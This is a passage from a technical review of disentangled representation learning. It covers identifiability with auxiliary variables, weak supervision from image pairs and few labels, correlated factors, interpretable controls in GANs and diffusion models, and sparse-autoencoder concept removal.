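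The kind of variation matters as well as the number of values. If machine 2 printed larger discs on average but with the same spread, u₁ and u₂ would both shift but remain independent, so the rotation would go undetected. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that if only the means of normal latent variables depend on u, the variables cannot be distinguished from their rotations.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial time series with five sources, divided into 40 segments with different statistics, using the segment number as the auxiliary variable u. The average correlation between each true source and its matching latent variable was above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the sources. The data satisfied the assumptions of their identifiability theorem by design. The guarantee for the trained model also requires infinite data and an encoder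 that can represent the true posterior. The usual encoder, which outputs a diagonal normal distribution, generally can't do this when the decoder is nonlinear. Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete data, after finding an error in the proof. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) adds that the iVAE's prior cannot represent dependence between latent variables that remains once u is known.

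### Pairs that share some factors

Two video frames taken a moment apart usually show almost the same scene. One joint of a robot arm may have turned while the rest of the arm and the lighting stayed the same. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that such pairs can identify the factors even if nobody records which ones changed. Their proof assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, the decoder is smooth and invertible, and every pair differs in the same known number of factors, k. A rotated model of the discs violates the last condition when k = 1, because two discs that differ only in size differ in both u₁ and u₂.

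The theorem also requires that each factor is sometimes the only one that two randomly drawn pairs both keep fixed. Taken literally, this excludes datasets where every pair differs in exactly one of five factors, since any two such pairs keep at least three of the same factors fixed. But an earlier step of the proof, which separates the changed factors from the shared ones, seems to cover that case directly, as long as each factor changes in some pairs.

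In practice k is unknown and varies, so Locatello and colleagues estimate it for each pair. Their main method, Ada-GVAE, trains as follows:

1. Encode both images, which gives two normal distributions for every latent variable.
2. For each variable, compute the KL divergence between its two distributions.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence. Treat variables below it as shared and the others as changed.
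4. For each shared variable, replace both distributions with one that has their average mean and average variance.
5. Decode both images and train on the β-VAE objective for the two together.

If four variables have divergences of 0.1, 3.0, 0.2 and 0.3, the threshold is 1.55, and only the second counts as changed. After the averaging, a shared variable has the same value for both images, so only the changed variables can encode differences between them.

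This penalises a model that mixes factors. Suppose a model has rotated size and hue by 30 degrees, and two discs differ in size by 1. Then u₁ differs by 0.87 and u₂ by 0.5. With equal noise, the divergence is proportional to the square of the difference, so it is three times as large for u₁. If some other variable has hardly changed, u₂ falls below the threshold. Averaging then erases the difference in u₂, and the decoder draws both discs slightly wrong. The model can avoid this error by aligning its axes with size and hue. At rotations between about 35 and 55 degrees, however, both variables exceed the threshold, so neither is averaged and the penalty disappears. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has no formal guarantee on arbitrary data, though it always finds the right number of changes once the encoder is disentangled.

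Researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs from five data sets and compared them with 9,000 models trained without pairs. Ada-GVAE, which learns from pairs, consistently had higher DCI disentanglement than the unsupervised models, and it remained competitive even when the researchers used full labels to pick the best of those models. Selecting among the models trained on pairs required no labels, because reconstruction error on the pairs was a good enough guide. The best β was usually 1, so pairs can replace the extra weight on the KL term that makes a β-VAE's images blurry.

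Performance on MPI3D was better when fewer factors changed between the paired images. Specifying exactly which factors had changed generally helped too, but only if the information was complete. When several factors had changed and GVAE, an older method, was given information about only one, it performed worse than Ada-GVAE with no such information. Training on pairs also doesn't remove the dependence on pixel distances, since Ada-GVAE was one of the methods that failed on Michlo and colleagues' moving squares.

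### A hundred labels

Labels identify the factors directly. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) asked how few are enough in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*. They trained more than 52,000 models on dSprites, Cars3D, smallNORB and 3D Shapes, assuming a user had labels for 100 or 1,000 images. A hundred images are 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D, the smallest of the four datasets.

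Researchers can train many models without labels, then use the labels to choose the model with the best disentanglement score. With 100 labels, MIG and DCI ranked models in much the same order as most scores computed on 10,000 separate test images. SAP was less reliable until it had 1,000 labels, because its classifiers need enough examples of each value, and the type of car in Cars3D has 183 possible values. In the researchers' other work, the same scores had looked unstable with 100 examples. They can still be useful for choosing models, probably because models from different seeds differ so much that even a noisy score can separate the good ones from the bad.

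The labels could also be imprecise. Locatello and colleagues grouped each factor's values into at most five bins, replaced 10% of the labels with random values, or labeled only two factors. Binning did no apparent harm, and the random values did little. Labeling only two factors reduced the agreement with the test scores more, though the agreement stayed high. They therefore advise labeling more factors roughly instead of a few precisely.

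The other way to use labels is in training, by adding a term to the objective that favors latent variables matching the labeled factors. With as few as 100 labels, this gave better disentanglement than using the labels to choose among models trained without them. It also removes the need to train many models and pick one; the selection experiments used 36 models per group.

The labels can be coarse. *Imitation Learning Based on Disentangled Representation Learning of Behavioral Characteristics* (2025) describes a model of human motion trained on movements that people labelled slow, normal or fast, coded as 0, 0.5 and 1. A small network must predict the label from one chosen latent variable, which ties that variable to speed.

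### Experiments as a source of information

In the grid world of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, actions moved the object, but laboratory experiments often leave a system's properties unchanged and reveal them through different outcomes. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model can learn from such experiments. For example, weighing an object measures a force that depends only on its mass m, and placing it in an electric field produces a force that depends only on its charge q.

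The model receives an observation of an object and the name of an experiment, and has to predict the outcome. An action-induced representation assigns each experiment a subset of the latent variables to predict from. It is minimal if it has no redundant variables and if, for every experiment, the subset and the outcome determine each other. For an object with mass m and charge q, the representation (m, q) is minimal, but (m, m + q) is not, because predicting the electric force would take both variables even though the force is a single number.

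Muñoz-Gil and colleagues prove that, for minimal representations whose latent values form a convex set, the variables common to any group of experiments are separate from all the others. A factor therefore gets its own latent variable if it is the only one that some experiment depends on, or the only one that several experiments share. Suppose one experiment weighs an object and the only other one both weighs it and measures the electric force. Mass (m) is common to both, so it gets its own variable. Charge (q) appears only together with mass, so the representation (m, m + q) is as good as (m, q).

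The VAIR architecture splits the encoder in two. One network receives the observation and outputs the means of the latent variables, while the other receives only the experiment and outputs the variances. The decoder predicts the outcome from the noisy latent values and the experiment. Because encoding a variable precisely increases the KL term, training adds full noise to any variable that an experiment doesn't need. The variances therefore show which variables each experiment depends on.

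In an abstract test with four factors, one experiment depended on the first and second factors, and the other on the second, third and fourth. Over 20 training runs, VAIR separated the second factor almost completely. It did much better on that factor than four other VAE variants, three of which also received the experiment as input. The other factors stayed partly mixed, as the theorem allows.

The second test simulated a charged particle that either collides with a heavy uncharged object or moves through an electric field. The model used one latent variable for each experiment, mass (m) for the collision and the charge-to-mass ratio (q/m) for the field. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues had expected it to use both mass and charge for the field, but the ratio is a correct and simpler description because the particle's path through the field depends only on q/m. Learning a variable for charge itself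 would require a different experiment. When the researchers added a strong magnetic field, which they treated as outside the experimenter's control, both outcomes depended on mass and charge, and each latent variable became a mixture of the two.

The third test used a pair of quantum bits, whose state takes 15 numbers to describe. The model was given 75 measurement probabilities and had to predict the result of one of 15 standard measurements. It learned 15 latent variables, each active for a single measurement and responding to one component of the state. A different set of measurements would have led to different variables. In all three tests, the observation contained full information about the factors, which may not be possible in a real laboratory.

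### When the factors are correlated

The theorem about pairs assumes independent factors, but real factors can be correlated. Taller people, for example, tend to have longer feet. When factors are correlated, a preference for independent latent variables can favor mixtures of the factors over the factors themselves. If size and hue each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the mixtures u₁ and u₂ have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a covariance of zero. If the variables are jointly normal, this zero covariance makes u₁ and u₂ independent, even though size and hue are correlated.

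Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that any model that matches the data perfectly must be entangled if its prior is factorized, the factors are dependent, and a smooth invertible map connects the prior to the distribution of the factors. A disentangled model would draw the factors independently and so produce combinations that the data lack.

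To see what happens in training, they correlated one pair of factors in each data set and trained the six VAE methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared. When the correlation in 3D Shapes was strong, one latent variable typically followed the joint rise in object size and viewing angle, and another followed the smaller departures from that trend. The table shows how entangled the correlated pair was, with the median for all other pairs in brackets. Higher numbers mean more entanglement.

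| Correlated factors | Strong | Medium | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two joints of the arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes and modest on the other two datasets, where the models separated the factors less well to begin with. The problem affects only one pair of factors, so scores averaged over all the factors can hide it.

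Träuble and colleagues tried two repairs. The first finds the two entangled latent variables in a trained model and replaces them with the output of a linear regression that predicts the two factors from them. With 100 labels, this lowered the 3D Shapes score from 0.38 to 0.17 under strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under medium correlation. With 10,000 labels, the score under strong correlation improved only to 0.15, still about twice the level of the other pairs. The linear version can fail if the factors have no natural order, as with object color, or if they are mixed across more than two latent variables.

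The second fix, training Ada-GVAE on pairs that differ in one factor, worked better. On 3D Shapes it often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation. The factors stayed correlated even in these pairs. When object size changed, the new size still had to suit the viewing angle, so the change was usually small. But the method needs pairs in which one of two linked factors changes alone. Such pairs are easy to generate on a computer but much harder to find for linked traits such as a person's height and foot length.

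Even with a label for every image, forcing a model to represent correlated factors independently loses information. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no model can store correlated factors in full in two independent subspaces. It proposes requiring independence only among examples that share the same value of a labeled factor. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, point out that this can still be too strict. Among recordings labeled "walking", for example, some people mostly stroll and others walk briskly, so walking style is correlated with the person. Hu and Chen's method looks for such subgroups during training and requires independence only within each one.

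### Collecting the information and choosing the factors

A hundred rough labels take little effort to collect, and Locatello and colleagues argue that they require fewer resources than the alternatives, because video takes more computation and a robot that has to act in the world learns slowly. Pairs can be easier to obtain than labels when a factor is hard to put into words. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) gives the example of collecting photographs of different people wearing the same glasses, which is simpler than defining labels for styles of glasses. A time or class label may already come with the data, but it is hard to check whether it changes the latent distributions in the way the iVAE requires.

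Labeling also requires knowing which factors to label. Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025) say in *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* that methods such as Ada-GVAE have had limited use on real data because the factors are generally unknown. They trained Ada-GVAE on pairs of artificial shapes with known texture, color, size and orientation, then adapted the model to unlabeled pictures of plankton and cells. On one plankton set, the latent variable for size correlated at −0.91 with the measured area of the organism (the sign is arbitrary), but the one for shape matched a measured shape feature less well. They could compute disentanglement scores only on the artificial shapes.

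Choosing the factors in advance can help. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that concepts people care about, such as "apple" and "red", often occur together, so a search for independent variables won't necessarily find them, whereas weak labels can steer a model towards them. In exploratory science, choosing in advance can be a drawback, because nobody may have thought to label the interesting factor. *What We Don't C* (2025) instead takes a trained model and builds a new representation conditioned on the features researchers already understand, so that they can search what remains for factors they haven't yet named.

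## How are large image generators given interpretable controls, and what does it cost in quality?

Most of the methods described so far train a model from the start to keep its factors separate. For a large image generator, it often takes less compute to search the trained model for controls. Santamaria and colleagues did this when they found color directions in FLUX's VAE.

Training for disentanglement changes the generator, so any loss of quality affects every image it makes. Controls found after training leave unedited images unchanged and can reduce quality only when someone uses them. But to edit a real photograph, the user must first find latent values that reproduce it, and any error in that reproduction is there before the edit begins.

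### What counts as control

A direction in a latent space is a good control if moving along it changes the target property, changes little else, and does so in every image. Let G(z) be the image that the generator makes from a latent vector z, d the direction, and α the size of the step. Let a be the target property and b₁ to bₘ the other properties that matter, each measured in units of its own spread over the data. Three numbers then describe the control:

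- The effect is the average of a(G(z + αd)) − a(G(z)).
- The leakage is the average size of the changes in b₁ to bₘ.
- The consistency is the share of images in which a moves the intended way by at least some chosen amount.

In the rotated disc model, u₁ has a large and perfectly consistent effect on size, but it changes hue just as much. A direction for hair color might instead change only hair color in most portraits but have no effect on bald heads. Leakage into other attributes usually grows with the size of the step, so a weak control can look like a clean one. A comparison between two controls is therefore fair only if both change the target attribute by the same amount.

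*Controlla* (Murthy, Karimi Monsefi and Ramnath, 2026) evaluates edits to the emotion on a face with separate scores for how often the result shows the intended emotion, how closely the face still resembles the reference person, and how smoothly the expression changes.

### Directions in GANs

GANs came first, and their methods are now mostly history, although some newer work on diffusion models still borrows from them. InfoGAN (2016) trains for interpretable variables from the start. It splits the generator's input into ordinary noise z and a short code c, and the generator minimizes

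V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c))

where V is the usual GAN objective, which the second network D tries to maximize, and I is the mutual information between the code and the image. Calculating I would require the posterior of c given an image, so InfoGAN trains another network, Q, to guess the code from the image. The quantity E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c), where H(c) is the code's entropy, never exceeds the true mutual information. If c has ten equally likely values, H(c) is 2.3 nats, and if Q always gives the right value a probability of 0.9, the bound is 2.2 nats.

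The extra term stops the generator from ignoring the code, but it does not favor giving each factor its own variable, because the mixtures u₁ and u₂ carry as much information as size and hue.

StyleGAN (2019) introduced an intermediate latent space, without adding a loss term to encourage disentanglement. A small network turns the random vector z into another vector, w. Each layer of the generator receives its own linear function of w, which scales that layer's channels (the separate maps of image features that it computes). The distribution of z has to be a round Gaussian, whatever the shape of the data. If the training images show discs of varying size and hue but no large red ones, every z must still produce a plausible disc, so the map from z to size and hue has to bend around the gap. The distribution of w can take the shape of the data, so straight lines in w can follow factors such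 as size and hue more closely.

Researchers then looked for useful directions in trained GANs:

- GANSpace (2020) draws many random vectors, computes w for each, and runs PCA on the results. The main directions become sliders, which users can apply to some layers and not others. PCA on z itself would find nothing, because a round cloud has no main directions.
- SeFa (2021) needs no samples. If a layer multiplies its latent input by a matrix A, a step of length 1 in direction n changes the result by An. SeFa picks the directions that make An longest, which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues.
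- StyleSpace (2021) works one stage later, with the numbers that scale the individual channels. Some single channels control one local feature of the image, though there are thousands of channels and many have overlapping effects.

GANSpace and SeFa rank directions by the size of the change they produce. A direction that produces a large change may not be meaningful, so someone has to look at the images and name each one. The two methods can still compete with models trained for disentanglement. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists DCI disentanglement scores on 3D Shapes and MPI3D-toy of 0.53 and 0.32 for SeFa, 0.28 and 0.23 for GANSpace, and 0.61 and 0.24 for β-TCVAE, which was trained for disentanglement.

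None of this harms the generator, but editing a photograph means losing some detail or some control. A standard GAN has no encoder, so the user must search for a latent code that reproduces the picture, a step called inversion. According to *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026), codes close to those the generator normally uses are easier to edit but lose details of the photograph, while less constrained codes reproduce finer details but respond less predictably to edits.

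### Where a small code enters a diffusion model

A diffusion model has no short latent vector to search. It starts from noise with as many numbers as the image, or as the compressed grid that a separate autoencoder makes of the image. Researchers who want a short code therefore add an encoder, which turns each training image into a list of vectors called tokens, ideally one per factor. The denoiser receives a noisy image xₜ, the noise level t and the tokens S of the clean image, and trains to minimize

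‖ε̂(xₜ, t, S) − ε‖²

where ε is the noise in the image and ε̂ is the prediction. When the noise is strong, the picture is nearly invisible and the tokens are the best source of information about it, so the encoder learns to put useful information there. The denoiser can supply fine detail that the tokens leave out. A small code therefore need not blur the image as it does in a VAE, although the invented detail may differ from the original.

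The tokens can enter the denoiser through adaptive normalization or cross-attention. Adaptive normalization uses them to rescale each feature map uniformly across positions. In cross-attention, the denoiser weights the tokens separately at each position and adds the weighted sum of their values. When Chi and colleagues replaced cross-attention with adaptive normalization in their model, DCI fell from 0.98 to 0.68 on 3D Shapes and from 0.71 to 0.44 on MPI3D-toy.

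DisDiff (2023) starts from a pretrained diffusion model and learns a separate correction to the denoising step for each factor. To keep the factors apart, it minimizes an upper bound on the mutual information between their codes. EncDiff (2024) drops that penalty. Its encoder outputs one number per factor, a small separate network expands each number into a token, and the tokens condition the diffusion model through cross-attention. EncDiff still reaches a DCI of 0.97 on 3D Shapes, compared with 0.72 for DisDiff, so how the code enters the model seems to matter more than an explicit penalty on dependence.

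### Swapping parts of the code

Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, start from what should happen when codes from two images are mixed. If each part of the code holds one factor, any mixture should decode to a believable picture. Their training adds four steps to ordinary reconstruction:

1. Encode two images and build a mixed code, taking each part from one image or the other at random.
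2. Decode the mixed code.
3. Use a frozen diffusion model, trained beforehand on the same data, to push the result towards realistic images.
4. Encode the result again, and require the new code to match the mixed code better than it matches the codes of other images.

Step 4 prevents the model from producing a realistic picture that has nothing to do with the mixed code. Steps 3 and 4 train only the encoder, because a decoder trained with it could learn to draw realistic pictures from badly separated codes.

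A rotated code can fail this test. Suppose size and hue are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A disc with both at 1 has u₁ = 1.41 and u₂ = 0, and a disc with size 1 and hue −1 has u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1.41. Taking u₁ from the first and u₂ from the second gives a size of 2, far larger than any disc in the data, and the realism loss should penalize it. If size and hue are normally distributed, however, every combination of u₁ and u₂ can occur, so the test is much less able to detect the rotation. The curved scramblings in Theorem 1 also pass the test. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee.

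On 3D Shapes, the method needed both the realism loss and the matching loss to reach its highest DCI score. Reconstruction alone gave 0.18, adding only the realism loss gave 0.22, adding only the matching loss gave 0.60, and adding both gave 0.89. In the main comparison, which averaged ten runs, the method scored 0.84 on 3D Shapes and 0.46 on MPI3D-toy. These scores were better than those of DisDiff with the same encoder and decoder design, but below those Chi and colleagues report for EncDiff.

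The user can also choose a mixing rule to suit the kind of factor they want. For properties of a whole image, each part of the mixed code must come from exactly one of the two images, because a face, for example, has only one nose. For objects, which are interchangeable within a scene, the model may draw any parts from either image. Switching to the object rule lowered DCI on 3D Shapes from 0.89 to 0.13. On scenes of several objects drawn in different artistic styles, a model using both rules transferred a style correctly 96.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the best of three rival methods. The user has to know beforehand which kinds of factor to expect.

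### Dividing up a flow

Flow matching replaces the gradual removal of noise with a learned velocity. Each training step draws noise z₀ and a compressed image z₁, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and forms the mixture zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁. The network predicts the velocity z₁ − z₀ from zₜ, t and the tokens. To generate an image, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity.

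This objective constrains only the total velocity, so several tokens could account for the same change. Chi and colleagues therefore divide the velocity v at each image position among 20 tokens, using attention weights that add up to 1. They add a penalty equal to the average squared cosine between the shares of different tokens, which is zero if the shares are orthogonal.

Because the weights are never negative, two shares can be orthogonal only if they occupy different positions. The penalty therefore works much better for factors that affect separate regions, such as floor color and wall color, than for factors that affect the same pixels, such as the hue and shape of one object. This may be why it helps only moderately. Removing it lowered DCI from 0.98 to 0.95 on 3D Shapes and from 0.71 to 0.64 on MPI3D-toy, while removing cross-attention lowered it much more.

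The table compares disentanglement, measured by TAD, with image quality, measured by FID, using figures that Chi and colleagues report. TAD uses celebrity photographs with labeled attributes and measures the gap between the best and second-best latent variables at predicting each attribute. Higher TAD and lower FID are better. DyGA (2025) is another diffusion method.

| Method | DCI, 3D Shapes | DCI, MPI3D-toy | TAD, faces | FID, faces |
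|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.611 | 0.240 | 0.137 | 96.3 |
| DisDiff | 0.723 | 0.337 | 0.305 | 18.2 |
| EncDiff | 0.969 | 0.685 | 0.638 | 14.8 |
| DyGA | 0.938 | 0.627 | 0.905 | 12.1 |
| Flow matching | 0.977 | 0.710 | 0.913 | 7.8 |

On the faces, the methods with better images also separate attributes better, whereas raising β in a VAE usually improves separation but worsens the images. However, each row uses a different generator, and a stronger generator lowers FID whether or not its factors are separate. The table therefore shows that a method can have both good separation and good images, but not whether separation reduces image quality. Testing that would require comparing the same flow with and without the penalty. Chi and colleagues chose the largest penalty weight that increased the diversity of the factors without degrading the flow loss or the samples, so results at that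 weight would not show any loss of quality that appears at higher weights.

Users also have to choose the number of tokens. Five is too few for the six factors in 3D Shapes, where DCI was 0.71 with five tokens and 0.97 with ten. On MPI3D-toy, going from 10 to 30 tokens raised DCI disentanglement from 0.65 to 0.76 but lowered completeness from 0.61 to 0.57. The extra tokens may be unused or may share factors that other tokens already encode. Either way, a person has to sort through 30 controls for seven factors.

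### Directions from the generator's own gradients

Retraining is unattractive for a generator such as SDXL, which turns text into images. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, leave the generator unchanged and search the space of text embeddings, the vectors that represent the words of a prompt. A prompt such as "a picture of a cat" produces many different cats depending on the starting noise, and the method turns those differences into controls:

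1. Generate many images from the same prompt.
2. Pick two, add noise to the first, and let the model predict a clean image from it.
3. Calculate how the embedding of "cat" would have to change to bring that prediction closer to the second image.
4. Repeat for thousands of pairs, and break the resulting gradients down into common directions.

Step 3 computes the gradient 2Jᵀ(f − x), where f is the predicted image, x is the second image and J is the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to the embedding. Multiplying by Jᵀ discards differences that the embedding cannot control. For step 4, Skierś and colleagues use PCA or a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder converts a vector into a much longer list of features, sets all but a few of them to zero, and reconstructs the vector from those that remain. Allowing only a few active features at once is meant to make each feature stand for one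 thing.

The method was first tested on a small model of colored shapes, where the directions that mattered in the embedding space were known. The recovered directions covered at least 94% of the true space for every shape. For circles, which varied in six ways, the method found eight dimensions, and only 73% of the recovered space was correct. In a larger model, moving the embedding along a discovered direction changed the image about three times as much as a random step of the same length.

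Skierś and colleagues had a vision-language model rate the differences between pairs of images from 1 to 5. With the sparse autoencoder, the difference in the target attribute averaged 4.8, while those in composition, background and style each averaged about 1.6 or less. These ratings measure intended and unintended changes, but they do not show that a direction makes the same change in every image. The researchers also note that some directions have no clear interpretation, and that changing the embedding of one word can affect how the model draws the others.

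Image quality did not suffer noticeably. In a study with 40 people, edited and unedited images did not differ significantly in fidelity. Another test used a distilled version of SDXL, which imitates the original in far fewer steps but produces less varied images. Random steps along the discovered directions reduced the FID, a measure of distance between two sets of images, between its images and the original model's from 50.3 to 25.1 for dogs, but only from 104.0 to 99.6 for monsters. Both comparisons use the original model's images as the standard, so they measure recovered variety, not closeness to real photographs.

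The search takes most of the compute. For each concept, Skierś and colleagues generated 10,000 images and computed 10,000 gradients through the diffusion model. They kept this manageable by using only the highest noise level, where the text has most of its influence.

### Borrowing controls from a GAN

GeoNaviDiff uses StyleSpace's clean controls to edit images in a diffusion model. Diffusion models have no ready list of controls, but they reproduce photographs well, which StyleSpace does badly. GeoNaviDiff keeps both generators frozen and trains a network, the Navigator, to translate a change in one StyleSpace channel into a change in the diffusion model's bottleneck features, which come from the narrowest layer of its denoiser.

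For each training photograph, the method makes two StyleGAN pictures, a plain reconstruction and a version with one channel changed. It adds the same noise to all three images, passes them through the denoiser, and measures how the bottleneck features differ between the two StyleGAN pictures. The Navigator learns to make the corresponding change to the photograph's features. This target is exactly zero if the channel does not change, whereas comparing the edited picture with the photograph would mix the edit with StyleGAN's reconstruction error.

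Image quality can also depend on how an edit changes the feature vector. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 0.5 to a feature vector of length 1 increases its length to √1.25, or about 1.12. Sun and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such changes in length cause visible artifacts, because the vector's length normally varies with the lengths of other features that bypass the bottleneck. They therefore rotate the vector, which keeps its length fixed.

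On a standard set of portraits, GeoNaviDiff had an FID of 26.8. Asyrp, an earlier method that adds a learned vector to the same features, scored 53.9, and a StyleGAN editor based on inversion scored 75.7. On a measure of unwanted change elsewhere in the image, the three scored 0.08, 0.18 and 0.30. Another GAN method, NaviGAN, caused only slightly more unwanted change than GeoNaviDiff, at 0.10, but its FID was 76.3. So GANs could already make edits with little unwanted change, and moving this control to a diffusion model mainly improved image quality.

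Comparing FIDs between papers is risky. Sun and colleagues report FIDs of 160 for DisDiff and 169 for EncDiff on their portraits, about ten times the figures that Chi and colleagues report on a different set of faces.

GeoNaviDiff needs more computation for each edit because it runs an unedited copy of the denoising process alongside the edited one to keep errors in early steps from building up. It also needs a StyleGAN trained on the same kind of image, and a person or a vision-language model has to pick out the channels with a recognizable meaning.

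### Coordinates with a guarantee

Neither ELROND nor GeoNaviDiff proves that its controls match the true factors. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) give such a proof for a frozen diffusion model in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, using the same kind of extra observation as the iVAE. They convert each frame of a video into the diffusion model's latent vector and train a small network to map that vector to a few coordinates. The network learns contrastively, by using the time or the commands sent to a robot to tell matching examples from mismatched ones.

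The guarantee has much the same form and limits as the iVAE's, but it also requires the diffusion vector to preserve all the information about the system's state.

Sandilya and colleagues tested the method on simulated videos of falling objects, a robot and a two-legged walker. With the two training objectives that the proof covers, the coordinates together predicted the true state almost perfectly (R² of 0.998 or more). But the average correlation between single coordinates and their best-matching state variables was only 0.63 to 0.70. The researchers conclude that single coordinates may not correspond to single physical variables. Part of the shortfall could also come from the measure, because the theorem allows each coordinate to be a nonlinear function of its variable, and nonlinearity lowers an ordinary correlation. If a coordinate were exactly the cube of a normally distributed variable,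 the correlation would be only 0.77.

An iVAE did about as well on both measures, so the diffusion model does not seem to make the state easier to recover. The diffusion model's advantage is that it is left unchanged and can still generate video. The experiments tested analysis more than editing. Sandilya and colleagues used the coordinates to predict how the walker would respond to new commands. They predicted the direction of the response correctly but underestimated its immediate size. They did not measure whether changing one coordinate would change one property of a generated frame.

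### Removing one concept and keeping its neighbors

Engineers can also use sparse autoencoders to control a diffusion model through its internal activations. To stop the model from drawing dogs, they can find the features that respond to dogs and suppress them during generation. But training a sparse autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and sharing a feature between related concepts can help with that. Suppressing "dogs in cartoon style" may therefore also spoil images of flowers in cartoon style.

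Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, add a second goal to the training of the autoencoder, which they call SAEParate. Its loss is

reconstruction loss + λ × contrastive loss

where the contrastive loss pulls together the features of images with the same concept label and pushes apart those with different labels. They also give the encoder an extra nonlinear layer, so that it has more freedom to rearrange overlapping concepts.

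The weight λ controls the trade-off between reconstruction and separation. Kim and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion to compare the result with SAeUron, an earlier method that trains the autoencoder mainly for reconstruction. The first four rows cover removing one combination of style and object, and the rest cover single styles or objects.

| Measure | SAeUron | SAEParate |
|---|---|---|
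| Combination removed | 63.0% | 94.1% |
| Same style kept for other objects | 17.0% | 93.5% |
| Same object kept in other styles | 75.8% | 91.7% |
| Unrelated combinations kept | 71.9% | 98.8% |
| Single object removed | 78.8% | 95.2% |
| Styles kept after removing an object | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| FID of the images to be kept | 62.2 | 64.0 |

Better separation greatly reduced the damage to related concepts, but it slightly worsened FID and made styles slightly less reliable after an object was removed. In a smaller test of the components, the extra layer alone did not improve removal. The contrastive loss alone raised object removal from 58% to 84% but cut style retention from 97% to 92%. With both components, object removal was 96% and style retention was 93%. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 changed the average score by only about one percentage point, with no steady trend.

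An imperfect autoencoder also does less harm here than in a VAE, because the method adds back whatever part of the activations the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Detail that the autoencoder misses can therefore still reach the image. The original generator is unchanged, and an engineer can switch the intervention off. The method increases generation time by about 2%, but training the autoencoder for objects took 46 hours on one high-end graphics processor and required labels for the concepts it was meant to separate.

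## Do disentangled representations improve accuracy or data efficiency on later tasks?

Besides control over the output, the usual argument for disentanglement is that later tasks should need fewer labeled examples. If a task depends on one factor, and one latent variable encodes that factor, a learner only has to find that variable.

Suppose the task is to classify discs as above or below average in size. A decision tree, which splits on one variable at a time, needs only one split on z₁. If it receives the 45-degree mixtures u₁ and u₂ instead, its best single split is right only 75% of the time, and one more split on each side raises that to 88%. The tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase, and it needs more examples to place each step. Logistic regression classifies by a weighted sum of the variables, so it can represent the straight boundary in either version, and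 with the usual penalty on squared weights its predictions are the same for both.

Whether disentangled representations help on later tasks depends on the learner as well as the representation. In *Synergies Between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Bertrand reports that they improve generalization when the predictors are sparse, meaning that each one uses only a few variables. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a model that learns many tasks at once must have a disentangled representation if every task's predictor uses as few variables as possible.

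### Scores that also reward information

Most studies train many models, compute a disentanglement score for each, and check whether models with higher scores do better on a later task. The main difficulty is that the scores partly measure informativeness, which would help on the task even without disentanglement.

Suppose two factors each have four equally likely values, and two models each give every factor its own latent variable. In the first model, each variable distinguishes all four values of its factor. In the second, each variable merges the values into two pairs, so it carries only 1 of the 2 bits. Neither model mixes the factors, but MIG is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A classifier that has to name a factor's value can be right every time with the first model and only half the time with the second. MIG would predict accuracy perfectly across such models, even though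 disentanglement wouldn't cause the difference in accuracy.

Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* that some scores are more exposed to this problem than others. DCI and SAP are computed by training predictors of the factors' values, and MIG is based on the mutual information between latent variables and factors. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores only measure how accurately a classifier can identify which factor was held fixed, and a variable can reveal that without encoding the factor's value precisely.

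### Learning from a hundred labels

In their 2019 study of more than 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues tested a simple later task, recovering the true factors from the representation, using logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On dSprites and its variants, models with higher disentanglement scores were also more accurate, except when disentanglement was measured by the modularity score. The relationship was weaker on 3D Shapes and weak or absent on other data sets, such as Cars3D. Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether disentanglement caused the higher accuracy or whether the scores reflected informativeness.

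"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested data efficiency by dividing each model's average accuracy with 100 labeled examples by its average accuracy with 10,000. A model whose factors are easy to find should lose little accuracy when labels are scarce, so its ratio should be high. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios, even with boosted trees, which should benefit most from separate variables.

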